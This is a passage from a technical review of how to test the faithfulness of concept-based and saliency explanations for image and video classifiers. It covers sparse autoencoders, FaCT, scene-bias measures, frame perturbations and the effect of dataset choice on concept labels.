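On Caltech-101, ICE and the sparse autoencoder have similar top-1 agreement (98.9% and 99.2%), but ICE's probability error is much higher (0.628 versus 0.195). ICE achieves high agreement easily because it fits each class's concepts to images of that class. The concepts for "piano" therefore respond most strongly to pianos, and the right class usually gets the highest score. The same concepts describe other images badly, so the scores of the other 100 classes are unreliable.

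Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. That seems too strong for the sparse autoencoder, because faithfulness is a matter of degree and they set no threshold for it. The autoencoder's age estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, while the network was wrong by 5.14 years. The autoencoder also had the lowest probability error on two other networks trained on Caltech-101, although its error on one of them, a VGG11, was 0.567.

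Some of the worst results may come from using importances in a way their designers didn't intend. CRAFT's importances measure how sensitive the output is to a concept, not whether the concept raises or lowers it. Neither the importances nor the concept values can be negative, so adding up their products tends to give every CelebA attribute a positive score. Most attributes are absent from most faces, which could explain an accuracy of 19.6% on a task where guessing would give 50%. The low accuracy is still a fair criticism of the explanation if readers are likely to treat the importances as weights.

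Using more concepts doesn't always make an explanation more faithful. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when there were few concepts, although it had done better than MCD in an earlier deletion test.

### What labels must add

SURF applies only to the final linear layer, where the classifier's calculation is already simple. It cannot show how earlier layers produced the activations that the final layer receives, and those earlier layers are where the network would have combined, say, legs and a mattress into a bed. The relation between concepts and output is no longer linear in earlier layers, and Kumar and Ahuja leave that case to future work.

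SURF also needs no concept labels, which makes it easy to apply but means that it can't test whether a concept's name is accurate. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* shows that an explanation has zero error if it uses a single concept per class, the class's own weight vector. That explanation amounts to "this is a bedroom because it scores highly for bedroom", from which the reader learns nothing.

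An evaluator could use a labelled dataset to test how well a concept's name describes what the concept contributes to the output. Suppose the "bed" concept averages 1.8 in photographs with a labelled bed and 0.1 in photographs without one. The evaluator replaces the measured value in each new photograph with 1.8 or 0.1, according to the label, and rebuilds the output. If the probability error rises only from 0.27 to 0.30, the presence of a bed accounts for most of what the concept contributes. If it rises to 0.60, the concept's contribution also depends on something other than whether a bed is present, such as the size of the bed or the style of the room.

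When the experimenter controls which concepts matter, labels can also show whether a method has found the right ones. Yeh and colleagues made images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the correct answers. They showed people the image patches closest to each discovered concept and asked which shape the patches had in common. People identified all five relevant shapes with Yeh and colleagues' own method, compared with an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier method that groups similar image segments. This test gives direct evidence about which concepts a method finds, but it depends on the classifier having learned the intended rule.

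*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proves that label errors do not harm such models if they are unrelated to the network's features. Missed objects are unlikely to meet this condition, because an annotator can overlook a bed only in a photograph that contains one, and photographs with beds have different activations from those without.

### Measures for sparse autoencoders

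The best method in the benchmark has its own literature on evaluation, most of it about language models. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j

where the d_j are learned directions, each treated as a concept, and most of the amounts z_j are zero for any one input. Researchers have used several measures to judge the result:

| Measure | What it compares | Main limitation |
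|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Original and rebuilt activations | The effect on the output is unclear |
| KL divergence or cross-entropy | Outputs from the original and rebuilt activations | Useful for ranking, but hard to interpret alone |
| Match to class weights | Each class's weight vector and the closest concept | Considers only one concept per class |
| Stability | Concepts from two training runs | Doesn't involve the output |
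| SURF | Classifier's output and a weighted sum of concepts | Covers only the final layer |

Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than the average activation. It can be high even when the output is badly wrong. If the activations are (10, 1) and a class score depends only on the second number, a reconstruction of (10, 0) keeps 99% of the squared length but loses the whole score. SURF would detect this because it measures the output.

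A good reconstruction also doesn't mean that the autoencoder has found the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

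Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a language model's activations while keeping every direction close to its random starting point. These autoencoders explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones, and worked about as well for editing facts in the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). Measures based on the model's output didn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of autoencoder either. They looked at a vision model only briefly, comparing the images that activated trained and random features. Some trained features were clearer, but many were ambiguous.

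The sparse autoencoder's probability error of 0.195 is therefore not enough to show that its directions are the ones the classifier uses. Running SURF on an autoencoder with nearly random directions would be a useful control. If that autoencoder's error were also about 0.2, the score would be weak evidence about the individual concepts.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of the problem in vision models. In *Archetypal SAE*, they trained the same autoencoder several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired each concept with its best match in another run and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. As a first approximation, they take this to mean that half the concepts survived and half were new, though the same average could arise if every concept shifted somewhat. Their version of the autoencoder, which requires each direction to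 be a weighted average of real activations, is much more stable.

(Fel and colleagues call the match to class weights "plausibility", which is not the usual sense of the word.)

### FaCT: a classifier that must use its concepts

Researchers can build a classifier that computes its output from the concepts, instead of approximating an existing classifier. Zhang and colleagues noted this option for ICE. With 30 or more concepts, classifying images from the rebuilt activations would reduce accuracy by 2% to 5%, but the explanation would match the new classifier perfectly.

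Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, take this approach at several depths of a network. They start with a network made of B-cos layers, which have no constant terms and act on any given image like a single matrix multiplication. They insert a sparse autoencoder and pass only its reconstruction to the later layers. Each logit is then an exact sum:

logit = Σ_k w_k u_k

Here u_k is the activation of concept k and w_k is the weight the later layers give it for this image. The full version also sums over locations in the image. In one photograph of a school bus, a "yellow" concept supplied 4.3% of the logit. A similar sum traces each concept's activation back to the pixels.

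Adding autoencoders to the B-cos networks reduced their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. The larger drawback for someone who needs to explain a classifier already in use is that FaCT explains a different classifier.

An exact sum also doesn't determine how much credit each concept should get. If a logit were the product of a bed value of 2 and a pillow value of 3, one could assign all 6 points to the bed, all 6 to the pillows, or 3 to each, and the sum would still be exact. The same problem arises in FaCT because the weights w_k depend on the image and its concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also removed concepts in order of their contributions, and the logit fell faster than when they used two other measures of importance. A few concepts that were active in every image caused much of the sharpest drop, but the ranking of the measures stayed the same when those concepts were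 kept in place. One of the other measures was at a disadvantage because the large number of concepts forced the researchers to run it with few samples.

### Scoring concepts without annotations

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues argue against using human-drawn outlines to judge whether a concept is consistent, meaning that it responds to similar things in different images. In a dataset of labelled object parts, they found concepts for a ship's mast and helmets, which nobody had annotated. Others were finer than the annotations, such as the windows of a minivan or the pale stripe on a dog's face. As with Network Dissection, these concepts would get a low IoU only because the dataset had no matching labels.

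Their alternative, the C²-score, uses features from DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels. For each image, they average the DINOv2 features over the region that activates the concept. They then calculate the cosine similarity between these averages for every pair of images, giving more weight to images that activate the concept strongly, and subtract the result for random regions. Without this subtraction, methods that find separate concepts for each class would have an unfair advantage, because random regions have an average similarity of about 0.40 within a single class but almost zero across the whole dataset.

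In the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the network's individual units. In an earlier block of a DenseNet, the figures were 0.39 and 0.11. The scores also matched human ratings fairly well. For 33 of 38 volunteers, the ranking of concepts by score had a correlation above 0.4 with their ratings of how interpretable the concepts were.

The argument against annotations is convincing as far as consistency goes, but the C²-score relies on DINOv2's features in place of the annotators' judgement. If DINOv2 gives similar features to snow and white sand, a concept that mixes the two will look consistent. The score also doesn't name the concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used FaCT to examine a photograph of basketball that the network had classified as volleyball, and found four concepts that contributed to both classes. When they used CLIP-Dissect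 to name these automatically, it labelled one "balls" and another "jerseys", but it labelled the concept they describe as limbs "flexible".

Annotations are still the more direct way to check such names, if they cover the concept. FaCT also works on CUB-200-2011. Its accuracy there fell by less than 1% in the later layers, and many of its concepts appear to be heads, beaks, legs and tails. An evaluator could apply Aysel and colleagues' location test to a concept named "beak", and the exact sum would then give the beak's contribution to the species score.

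## Testing explanations of video classifiers

A video classifier receives a sequence of frames, so a full explanation of its output has to identify when the evidence appears as well as where, and should also identify what kind of evidence it is. Suppose a classifier labels a clip "washing", and a saliency map highlights the sink, the tap and a pair of wet hands in every frame. The network may have detected the rubbing movement of the hands, or it may have recognised the sink, which it could have done from a photograph. The map could look the same in both cases. The action label can't show whether the classifier used the movement, the objects or the background, because it covers the whole clip and records only what the person did.

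### Measuring scene shortcuts

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measure how much the scenes in a dataset give away about the actions:

scene bias = log(accuracy from scene features / accuracy from guessing)

The accuracy from scene features is that of a linear classifier trained on top of a fixed network, which had been trained on Places365 to recognise scenes. On UCF-101, a dataset of 101 actions, its accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 1.0% for guessing, so the scene bias is log(59.7/1.0), or 4.09. A dataset whose scenes reveal nothing about the action would score 0. Diving48, in which every clip shows a dive, scores 1.26. The scene network's features probably also respond to objects and people, so the score may measure more than the bias from backgrounds.

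This score describes the dataset, so a video classifier trained on UCF-101 could still ignore the scene. Choi and colleagues also trained a scene classifier on the features of an action network, which had been trained on 200 of the Kinetics classes. It identified the scene 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Kinetics has no scene labels, so they used the Places365 network's predictions as the correct answers. As with any probe, this result shows that the features contain information about the scene, but not that the action classifier uses it.

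They then trained the action network again with two extra penalties, one for features that revealed the scene and one for confident predictions when boxes of average colour covered all the people. The scene classifier's accuracy fell to 2.9%. After further training on other datasets, the new network was more accurate than the original, with 20.5% accuracy compared with 18.0% on Diving48 and 84.5% compared with 83.5% on UCF-101. The relative gain tended to be larger on datasets with less scene bias, as one would expect if the original network had relied on scenes.

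A pair of networks like this is also useful for testing explanations, because a faithful saliency map should move from the background to the people after the second training. Choi and colleagues show a few class activation maps that shift this way, but they don't measure the change across a dataset.

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, test whether a network's units encode static information, which a single frame contains, dynamic information, which takes several frames to see, or both. They compare each unit's activations on two versions of a video. In the static comparison, the versions have the same frames in different orders. In the dynamic comparison, the frames are in the same order but in different artistic styles, which changes the colours and textures but keeps the movement. A unit is static if its activations correlate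 above 0.5 in the static comparison only, dynamic if they do so in the dynamic comparison only, and joint if they do so in both.

Most of the networks trained on Kinetics had only static and joint units in their last layer. The main exceptions were networks or branches that take in many closely spaced frames. Kowal and colleagues also calculated static and dynamic scores for the whole layer and compared three training datasets, using one network that samples frames slowly and one that samples them fast:

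| Training data | Slow network: static | Slow network: dynamic | Fast network: static | Fast network: dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| Something-Something V2 | 30.7% | 28.2% | 21.9% | 31.6% |

The percentages are relative scores, not counts of units, and they don't add up to 100 because the formula also gives a share to pairs of identical videos, as a baseline. Networks trained on Something-Something were the least static, but even there the slow network's static score was slightly higher than its dynamic score. The result for Diving48 is more surprising, because its creators designed it to require attention to movement. The test videos also differed between the three datasets, which weakens the comparison.

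As a check, Kowal and colleagues trained and tested networks on shuffled frames. Accuracy fell more on Something-Something than on Kinetics or Diving48. Because these were new networks, the result shows how much a network can learn from each dataset without frame order. An existing network might still use the order even where it doesn't need to. A follow-up, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), uses the same approach.

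*TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also finds that predictions depend more on movement for Something-Something, although it compares the dataset with UCF-101 instead of Kinetics. Its classifier is built on VideoMAE, a newer transformer network, and calculates its output from concepts for movements, objects and scenes. Removing the five most important movement concepts for each clip changed 48.7% of predictions on a subset of Something-Something and 15.9% on UCF-101.

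### Changing the clip

Evaluators can find out what an existing classifier uses by changing the clip and measuring the change in its output. Each change has a side effect that could also alter the output:

| Change | What the evaluator knows in advance | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out frames | The content of those frames is missing | Flashes of black or grey |
| Freeze frames (replace them with copies of a kept frame) | With one frame kept, the clip contains no movement | An unnaturally still clip, or jumps if several frames remain |
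| Shuffle frames | Every frame keeps its content but the order is lost | False movements as objects jump about |
| Reverse the clip | Some actions turn into their opposites | Impossible events, such as water rising into a jug |
| Rotate the clip by 90° | Movement to the left becomes movement down or up | Rooms and people on their side |
| Swap the background | The person's movement and the correct label stay the same | Cut-out edges and mismatched lighting or camera movement |
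| Cover the people | The action itself is out of sight | Boxes that reveal where the people are and how they move |

The evaluator starts with knowledge about the input or the correct label and runs the test to find out how the classifier reacts. If the score stays at 0.90 when the evaluator replaces every frame with a copy of the same one, the classifier didn't need movement, and an explanation that attributes most of the score to a movement is misleading. However, a still frame can contain hints of movement, such as motion blur or a raised arm.

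Shuffling is a poor test for repetitive actions, because a shuffled clip of someone stirring soup may still look like stirring. Reversing a clip keeps all the frames and the amount of movement between them, but it changes the label predictably only when the action has a direction. For example, "moving something from left to right" becomes "moving something from right to left", but a reversed clip of someone clapping still shows clapping.

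If the score falls after a background swap, it may be because the original scene is missing or because there are visible edges around the person. As a control, the evaluator can paste the person into a different clip of the same kind of place. The control clip has the same edges but a suitable scene, so if the score falls further with an unsuitable scene, that is better evidence that the classifier uses the scene as a shortcut.

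### Separating movement from appearance

In this invented example, two classifiers both give a clip a score of 0.90 for "putting down a plate". Their saliency maps are identical and highlight the hand and the plate. The evaluator makes three versions of the clip. The first is frozen on one frame. In the second, plain grey shapes follow the same paths as the hand and the plate. In the third, the grey shapes are frozen.

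| Version of the clip | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Frozen | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Grey shapes, moving | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Grey shapes, frozen | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For classifier A, removing the movement lowers the score by 0.60 if the hand and plate are visible and by 0.65 if they are grey shapes, an average of 0.625. Removing the appearance lowers it by 0.15 if the shapes move and by 0.20 if they don't, an average of 0.175. The two averages add up to the full drop of 0.80. For classifier B, the averages are 0.10 for movement and 0.70 for appearance. An explanation that attributes the prediction mainly to the lowering of the plate is therefore right for A and wrong for B, a difference that isn't visible in the saliency maps.

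Shuffling alone could have exaggerated the role of movement. Suppose it lowers A's score to 0.15, a drop of 0.75. Freezing removes all the movement but lowers the score by only 0.60, so the other 0.15 probably comes from false movements that resemble another action. The evaluator should also repeat the freezing test with several different frames, because a frame showing the plate already on the table may give a different score from one showing it in the air.

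### Comparing removal methods

Most saliency methods for video produce one map over all the pixels in all the frames, without making this separation. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) compared ten such methods on three networks, using 30 correctly classified clips from each of three datasets: Kinetics-400, UCF-101 and ETRI-Activity3D, which shows everyday activities filmed with fixed cameras. This makes 2,700 combinations of method, network and clip, though two of the methods don't work on TimeSformer, the only transformer in the study.

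The table shows results for five of the methods on TPN, a convolutional network. Average drop measures how far the class score falls when the parts of the clip that a map marks as unimportant are blurred. Lower is better for both average drop and deletion.

| Method | How it finds important regions | Deletion | Average drop | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | Blurs random halves of about 200 irregular regions and fits a linear model | 0.150 | 31.9% | 33.3% |
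| Video RISE | Blurs random halves of 196 blocks and averages the scores | 0.179 | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Video SOS | Blurs one block at a time | 0.258 | 40.2% | 53.3% |
| Video LOCO | Blurs one irregular region at a time | 0.242 | 76.2% | 36.7% |
| Saliency tubes | Combines activations from the last layer | 0.170 | 19.1% | 26.7% |

The best method depends on the measure. Video LIME also had the best deletion and insertion scores on the other two networks, and Video RISE had the best average drop. As with RISE on photographs, Video LIME may have done well partly because it resembles the test, since both blur regions. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that maps score better on average drop when they leave less of the clip blurred, which would help explain Video RISE's result.

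The pointing game is the least informative about faithfulness. Its reference regions are boxes around the people, and in a clip of cricket bowling several methods highlighted the wicket, which is outside the box. Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude, as Baniecki and colleagues did for X-rays, that such scores are better for comparing networks than for comparing explanation methods. The sample is also small, and Video SOS's lead over Video LOCO on TPN amounts to five clips out of 30.

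The choice of filling matters in video too. When Gaya-Morey and colleagues filled regions with a plain colour such as black, the networks often failed to recognise the action whichever region was filled, so they used blur throughout. They recommend measuring how sensitive each network is to random damage and accounting for this in the deletion and insertion scores.

The way a method divides a clip into regions can also prevent it from locating evidence in time. Some methods outline regions in the first frame and follow them using optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames. Each region gets one importance value for the whole clip, and an object that enters later has no region of its own. Dividing the clip into blocks that cover only a few frames avoids both problems. But blurring a block still removes appearance and movement together, so even a perfect deletion score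 wouldn't distinguish classifier A from classifier B.

### Separate masks for where and when

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, explain a prediction with two masks. The appearance mask selects pixels, and the motion mask selects some of the eight frames that the classifier receives. The method is post-hoc, meaning that it explains a classifier after training without changing it. For each clip, it:

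1. blurs the pixels outside the appearance mask;
2. replaces each frame outside the motion mask with the nearest selected frame;
3. adjusts both masks over 500 steps to keep the classifier's scores high while selecting as little as possible.

EPIC-Kitchens and EGTEA, two datasets of kitchen activities filmed from the wearer's point of view, label each action with a verb and a noun, such as "put down" and "plate". The classifiers predict the verb and noun separately, so the noun score can guide the appearance mask and the verb score can guide the motion mask. Something-Something has a single label for each action, so Vasu and colleagues instead encourage the motion mask to select frames with a lot of movement.

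They measure faithfulness in two ways. The retention score is the share of clips whose prediction stays the same when only the selected content remains. The removal score is the share whose prediction changes when the selected content is removed. Each cell gives the result for TSM, a convolutional network, followed by TimeSformer:

| | EGTEA | EPIC-Kitchens | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
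| Retention, appearance | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| Retention, motion | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.13 / 0.41 |
| Removal, appearance | 0.25 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.52 |
| Removal, motion | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.42 |
| Pixels selected | 12% / 11% | 10% / 10% | 23% / 24% |
| Frames selected | 38% / 34% | 25% / 28% | 22% / 26% |

The weakest result is the retention score of 0.13 for TSM on Something-Something. The motion mask selected fewer than two of the eight frames on average, and these were rarely enough to preserve the prediction. Removing the selected frames still changed the prediction in 62% of clips, so they often mattered, but the explanation missed other frames that the prediction depended on. In a separate test on 50 clips, the motion mask selected 67% of the frames, but retention was only 0.465.

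On EPIC-Kitchens, by contrast, about two frames were enough to preserve the verb TSM predicted in 98% of clips. Vasu and colleagues treat this as a success for the explanation, but it also suggests that the classifier needs little continuous movement to recognise most kitchen actions. The two results fit the earlier finding that recognising actions in Something-Something depends more on movement, but they are not conclusive, because the method searches for frames that keep the score high and may find combinations that work for odd reasons.

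Vasu and colleagues also conclude that their method has the highest removal scores for both masks, but their results don't support this. STEP, an older method to which they added a motion mask, had a higher appearance removal score than theirs on every dataset and network. For TSM on EPIC-Kitchens, for example, STEP scored 0.87 and their method scored 0.44. Their method had the highest motion removal score for TSM on all three datasets, but not for TimeSformer on Something-Something.

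The comparison with STEP is not quite fair to the new method either, because STEP's appearance masks covered 61% to 79% of the pixels, and removing more of a clip is more likely to change the prediction. Random masks of the same size would have been a useful control. Mask size also affects insertion scores. When Vasu and colleagues enlarged artificial masks from 5% to 60% of the clip but kept the share of important pixels the same, insertion scores rose by 16% to 61%, while deletion scores fell by only 9% to 12%.

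The motion mask may reflect objects as well as movement. If the tap is visible in only one frame, replacing that frame removes the tap along with any movement, so the mask shows when the evidence appears, not what kind of evidence it is. Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is imperfect. They measured how strongly the noun and verb scores influence each mask and found that the wrong score typically had about as much influence as the right one.

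Vasu and colleagues also used the masks to look for shortcuts. Among the verbs predicted for 200 EGTEA clips, "wash" had the fewest frames selected by the motion mask, an average of 0.8 out of eight, but the classifier's average confidence was 89.5%. The classifier may therefore recognise washing from the sink or running water. They present this as a hypothesis, since it rests on only five clips. To test it, they propose freezing each clip on the frame whose appearance matters most. If the score for "wash" hardly changes, the classifier doesn't need the washing movement.

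### Concepts found in trained networks

A mask can show where and when the evidence appears, but people still have to guess what it is. Concept-based methods are meant to name it. Ji and colleagues extended TCAV to video networks in 2023, and Saha and colleagues introduced Video-TCAV in 2024. According to Vasu and colleagues, Saha's team found that concepts involving change over time were more informative about actions than static ones.

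These methods share TCAV's problems with false alarms and with directions that detect a concept but don't represent its effect. Video adds another problem, because a direction trained to separate clips of pouring from random clips may represent jugs and kitchens rather than pouring. Using frozen copies of the pouring clips as the negative examples would keep the objects the same in both sets, so the direction would have to represent something about the movement or the stillness of the copies. Reversed copies would avoid the stillness but would test only for the direction of movement.

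*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal et al., 2024) introduces VTCD, a method that needs no example clips. VTCD clusters a video transformer's activations into tubes, which are regions that continue across frames, and measures how much the tubes affect the predictions. This tests whether the network uses a concept, but a tube around a baseball player could represent the swing, the helmet or the shirt. An evaluator could freeze the clip, and if the concept stays active, it probably represents appearance.

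### Classifiers built to be interpretable

Other researchers build the explanation into the model, for example by giving a network attention weights, which determine how much each region or frame contributes to later calculations. Rizzo, Conati and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models*, tested such weights in networks that estimate the colour of the light in a video. They replaced the learned weights with random ones and checked whether the error increased, since weights that make no difference can't explain the output. They also transferred the weights to a network without memory of earlier frames, to see whether the weights carried useful information about the sequence. Attention failed these tests, but a related measure called confidence, which the network learns together with its colour estimates, passed. The result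 is a reason not to trust attention weights just because they are part of the model, although the task wasn't classification.

*Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), presents DANCE, a concept bottleneck model for actions. They keep an existing video network fixed and train only the concept layer and a linear classifier. The movement concepts are clusters of human pose sequences, so the reader sees a moving stick figure instead of a phrase. A language model suggests the object and scene concepts. Each concept contributes its value multiplied by its weight to the class score, so the explanation of the last step is exact. It remains uncertain whether a concept's value depends on the movement or object that the reader sees. Like FaCT, DANCE explains a new classifier, whose accuracy on UCF-101 was 87.5%, compared with 88.4% for a standard classifier.

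When Lee, Lee and colleagues reversed a clip of someone bowing, the prediction changed to "burpee", an exercise that includes standing up, and the main concepts changed to upward movements. This is encouraging, but it is a single example.

They also ran DANCE on UCF-101-SCUBA, a version of UCF-101 with altered backgrounds. A movement concept suited to volleyball spiking was active, but the model gave it zero weight for that class. Changing the weight to 1 corrected 98 mistakes, added one and raised accuracy from 84.0% to 86.5%. The explanation had correctly shown that the classifier ignored this movement. This result doesn't show that DANCE avoids scene shortcuts in general, and the researchers chose the classes to edit after looking at the results.

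### TraCE and the direction of movement

Pose sequences can't represent a rolling ball, so TraCE, the classifier by Lee, Hong and colleagues, uses optical flow to follow moving points through each clip. It then clusters their paths into movement concepts. Like DANCE, it also uses object and scene concepts and a linear classifier. Its average accuracy across four action datasets was 1.0 percentage point below that of a standard classifier.

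To test whether TraCE responds to direction, Lee, Hong and colleagues selected 572 Something-Something clips of objects moving left, right, up or down. They reversed each clip or rotated it by 90° anticlockwise, and counted how often the predicted direction changed as expected:

| Change to the clip | Moving left | Moving right | Moving up | Moving down | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 90.4% | 84.0% | 55.8% | 94.0% | 79.2% |
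| Rotation | 83.3% | 90.8% | 44.2% | 45.2% | 63.1% |

The overall result for reversal is close to the classifier's 81.1% accuracy on the original clips, but the result for upward movement is much lower. The result for rotation is also lower, perhaps partly because rooms on their side look unfamiliar.

These figures measure the classifier's predictions, and an explanation could be wrong even if every prediction changed correctly. Lee, Hong and colleagues therefore gave each movement concept a direction, based on the path at the centre of its cluster. When the classifier answered correctly after reversal, 80.1% of the five most active movement concepts pointed in the new direction. When it answered incorrectly, 32.8% did, compared with 25% by chance. Some of this difference is expected, because TraCE calculates its predictions from these concepts.

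Removing the five movement concepts with the largest contributions changed 48.7% of predictions on the Something-Something subset, while removing five random ones changed 3.7%. This is an easy test for a linear classifier, since removing the largest contributions to a class must lower its score the most. A better test selects concepts by their direction. Removing concepts whose direction matched the true one lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 56.9%. Removing the same number that pointed the opposite way, or a random set with other directions, raised accuracy by about one point. This supports the claim that the concepts' directions describe what they contribute to the output.

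The object and scene concepts are less convincing. Without any movement concepts, TraCE still classified 74.6% of clips correctly on the full Something-Something subset, compared with 84.2% with all its concepts. The subset consists of pairs of actions that differ in direction, so the objects and scene should seldom reveal which of the two is correct. If both actions in a pair are equally common, accuracy should be about 50% at best. The object and scene values therefore probably contain information about movement, which is possible because TraCE calculates them from the same video features as the movement concepts. If an explanation attributes a prediction to "table", part of that contribution may come from a movement across the table.

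Lee, Hong and colleagues found that the most active object and scene concepts had similar meanings before and after reversal. But small changes in the concepts' values can reveal the direction even when the names stay the same. An evaluator could check this by training a classifier to predict the direction from the object and scene values alone.

### What users prefer

In the DANCE and TraCE studies, participants also chose which explanations they found more helpful, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness. More than 70% of responses favoured DANCE over each of three alternatives, including VTCD. In the later TraCE study, at least 93% of responses favoured TraCE over DANCE and over a model with movement concepts described in words.

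Ratings of single concepts also vary widely between studies. In the study by Lee, Lee and colleagues, participants rated how well DANCE's movement concepts matched the clips that activated them, and the average was 4.3 out of 5. In the TraCE study, which used different datasets, the average was 2.52.

In a control, participants in the TraCE study saw the same clips with a randomly chosen concept. The average rating for TraCE fell from 4.22 to 2.67, so people could tell that the random concepts were wrong. DANCE's average rating with random concepts was 2.55, almost the same as with the real ones. Lee, Hong and colleagues suggest that many of the pose sequences looked alike because the clips showed simple, repetitive movements. If so, DANCE's low rating is partly due to the choice of clips, and it might do better on more varied actions.

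## How the choice of labelled dataset changes the result

Most of the tests so far use a labelled dataset, so their results depend on which images it contains and which concepts people labelled.

### One classifier, two datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier, a ResNet18 trained on Places365, first with 19,733 images from ADE20K and then with the 10,103 Pascal images. With each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression from the concept labels to the classifier's predictions, named units with Network Dissection, and trained concept activation vectors. These are the concepts with the largest weights in the regressions for five of the scenes:

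| Scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Microphone, book, paper |
| Tree farm | Tree, hedge, land, path, pole | Tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

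Some of these differences are probably noise. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the regressions to 60% of each dataset, which for Pascal is about 6,060 images. Across 365 possible scenes, that averages 17 images per scene, too few to choose reliably among hundreds of concepts. ADE20K has about 32 per scene, which is also a small number.

The unit names also changed. Of 123 units that passed Network Dissection's threshold with both datasets, 60 got very different names. One was "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal, and another was "washer" with ADE20K and "bicycle" with Pascal. The appendix to the longer version of the paper gives 69 instead of 60, and the count depends on how different two names have to be to be counted. Some of the other changes are only differences in vocabulary, such as "autobus" and "bus".

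Ramaswamy and colleagues compared concept activation vectors for 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% on ADE20K and 88% on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the ADE20K and Pascal vectors for the same concept was only 0.078 (0.087 in the accompanying figure). The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". In a layer of 512 units, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so most of these pairs were not much more alike than random directions.

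Two vectors can point in very different directions and still detect the same thing. In the earlier example of beds and bright light, the reading direction for beds was (1, −1) because light changed the activations along (1, 1). If the main distraction in another dataset changed the activations along (1, −1), the right vector would be (1, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, but each measures the amount of bed correctly in its own dataset. They can still give opposite TCAV scores, because TCAV treats each one as the direction in which a bed would change the activations.

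Comparing vectors from two halves of ADE20K would be a useful control. If their similarity were also low, the cause would be the small number of examples rather than the difference between the datasets.

### Base rates

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets have different distributions. One difference is in each concept's base rate, the share of images that contain it. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images.

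In this invented example, a unit is active in 80% of images with dogs and 5% of images without them. Each invented dataset has 10,000 images and the same proportion of images with dogs as the real dataset it represents.

| | Pascal's base rate | ADE20K's base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images with dogs | 1,200 | 50 |
| Images with dogs that activate the unit | 960 | 40 |
| Other images that activate the unit | 440 | 498 |
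| Share of activating images that contain a dog | 69% | 7% |
| IoU over whole images | 0.59 | 0.07 |

The unit responds to dogs in the same way with both datasets, but an evaluator would probably name it after dogs with the first and after something else with the second. Base rates affect the regressions similarly, because a concept that appears in 0.5% of images can improve the fit only slightly, so the penalty on the size of the weights tends to remove it.

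In their appendix, Ramaswamy and colleagues check whether units with two very different names simply respond to both concepts. They rule this out for most of them because only seven of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both. This check is weak when one of the concepts is rare in the dataset. A unit that responds to both horses and pool tables could still have a very low IoU for "horse" if the dataset has few horses.

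The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it is hard to estimate when a concept is rare. Yan and colleagues give the margin of error for a single concept as

√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

where ρ is the base rate, n is the number of images and 1 − δ is the confidence. At 95% confidence, the margin for dogs is about 0.14 with ADE20K and 0.04 with Pascal, even though ADE20K has nearly twice as many images.

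Images of the same scene can also differ between datasets. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20K shows whole bedrooms. An explanation fitted to Pascal is therefore unlikely to include curtains, even if the classifier uses them.

### Are the concepts too hard to learn?

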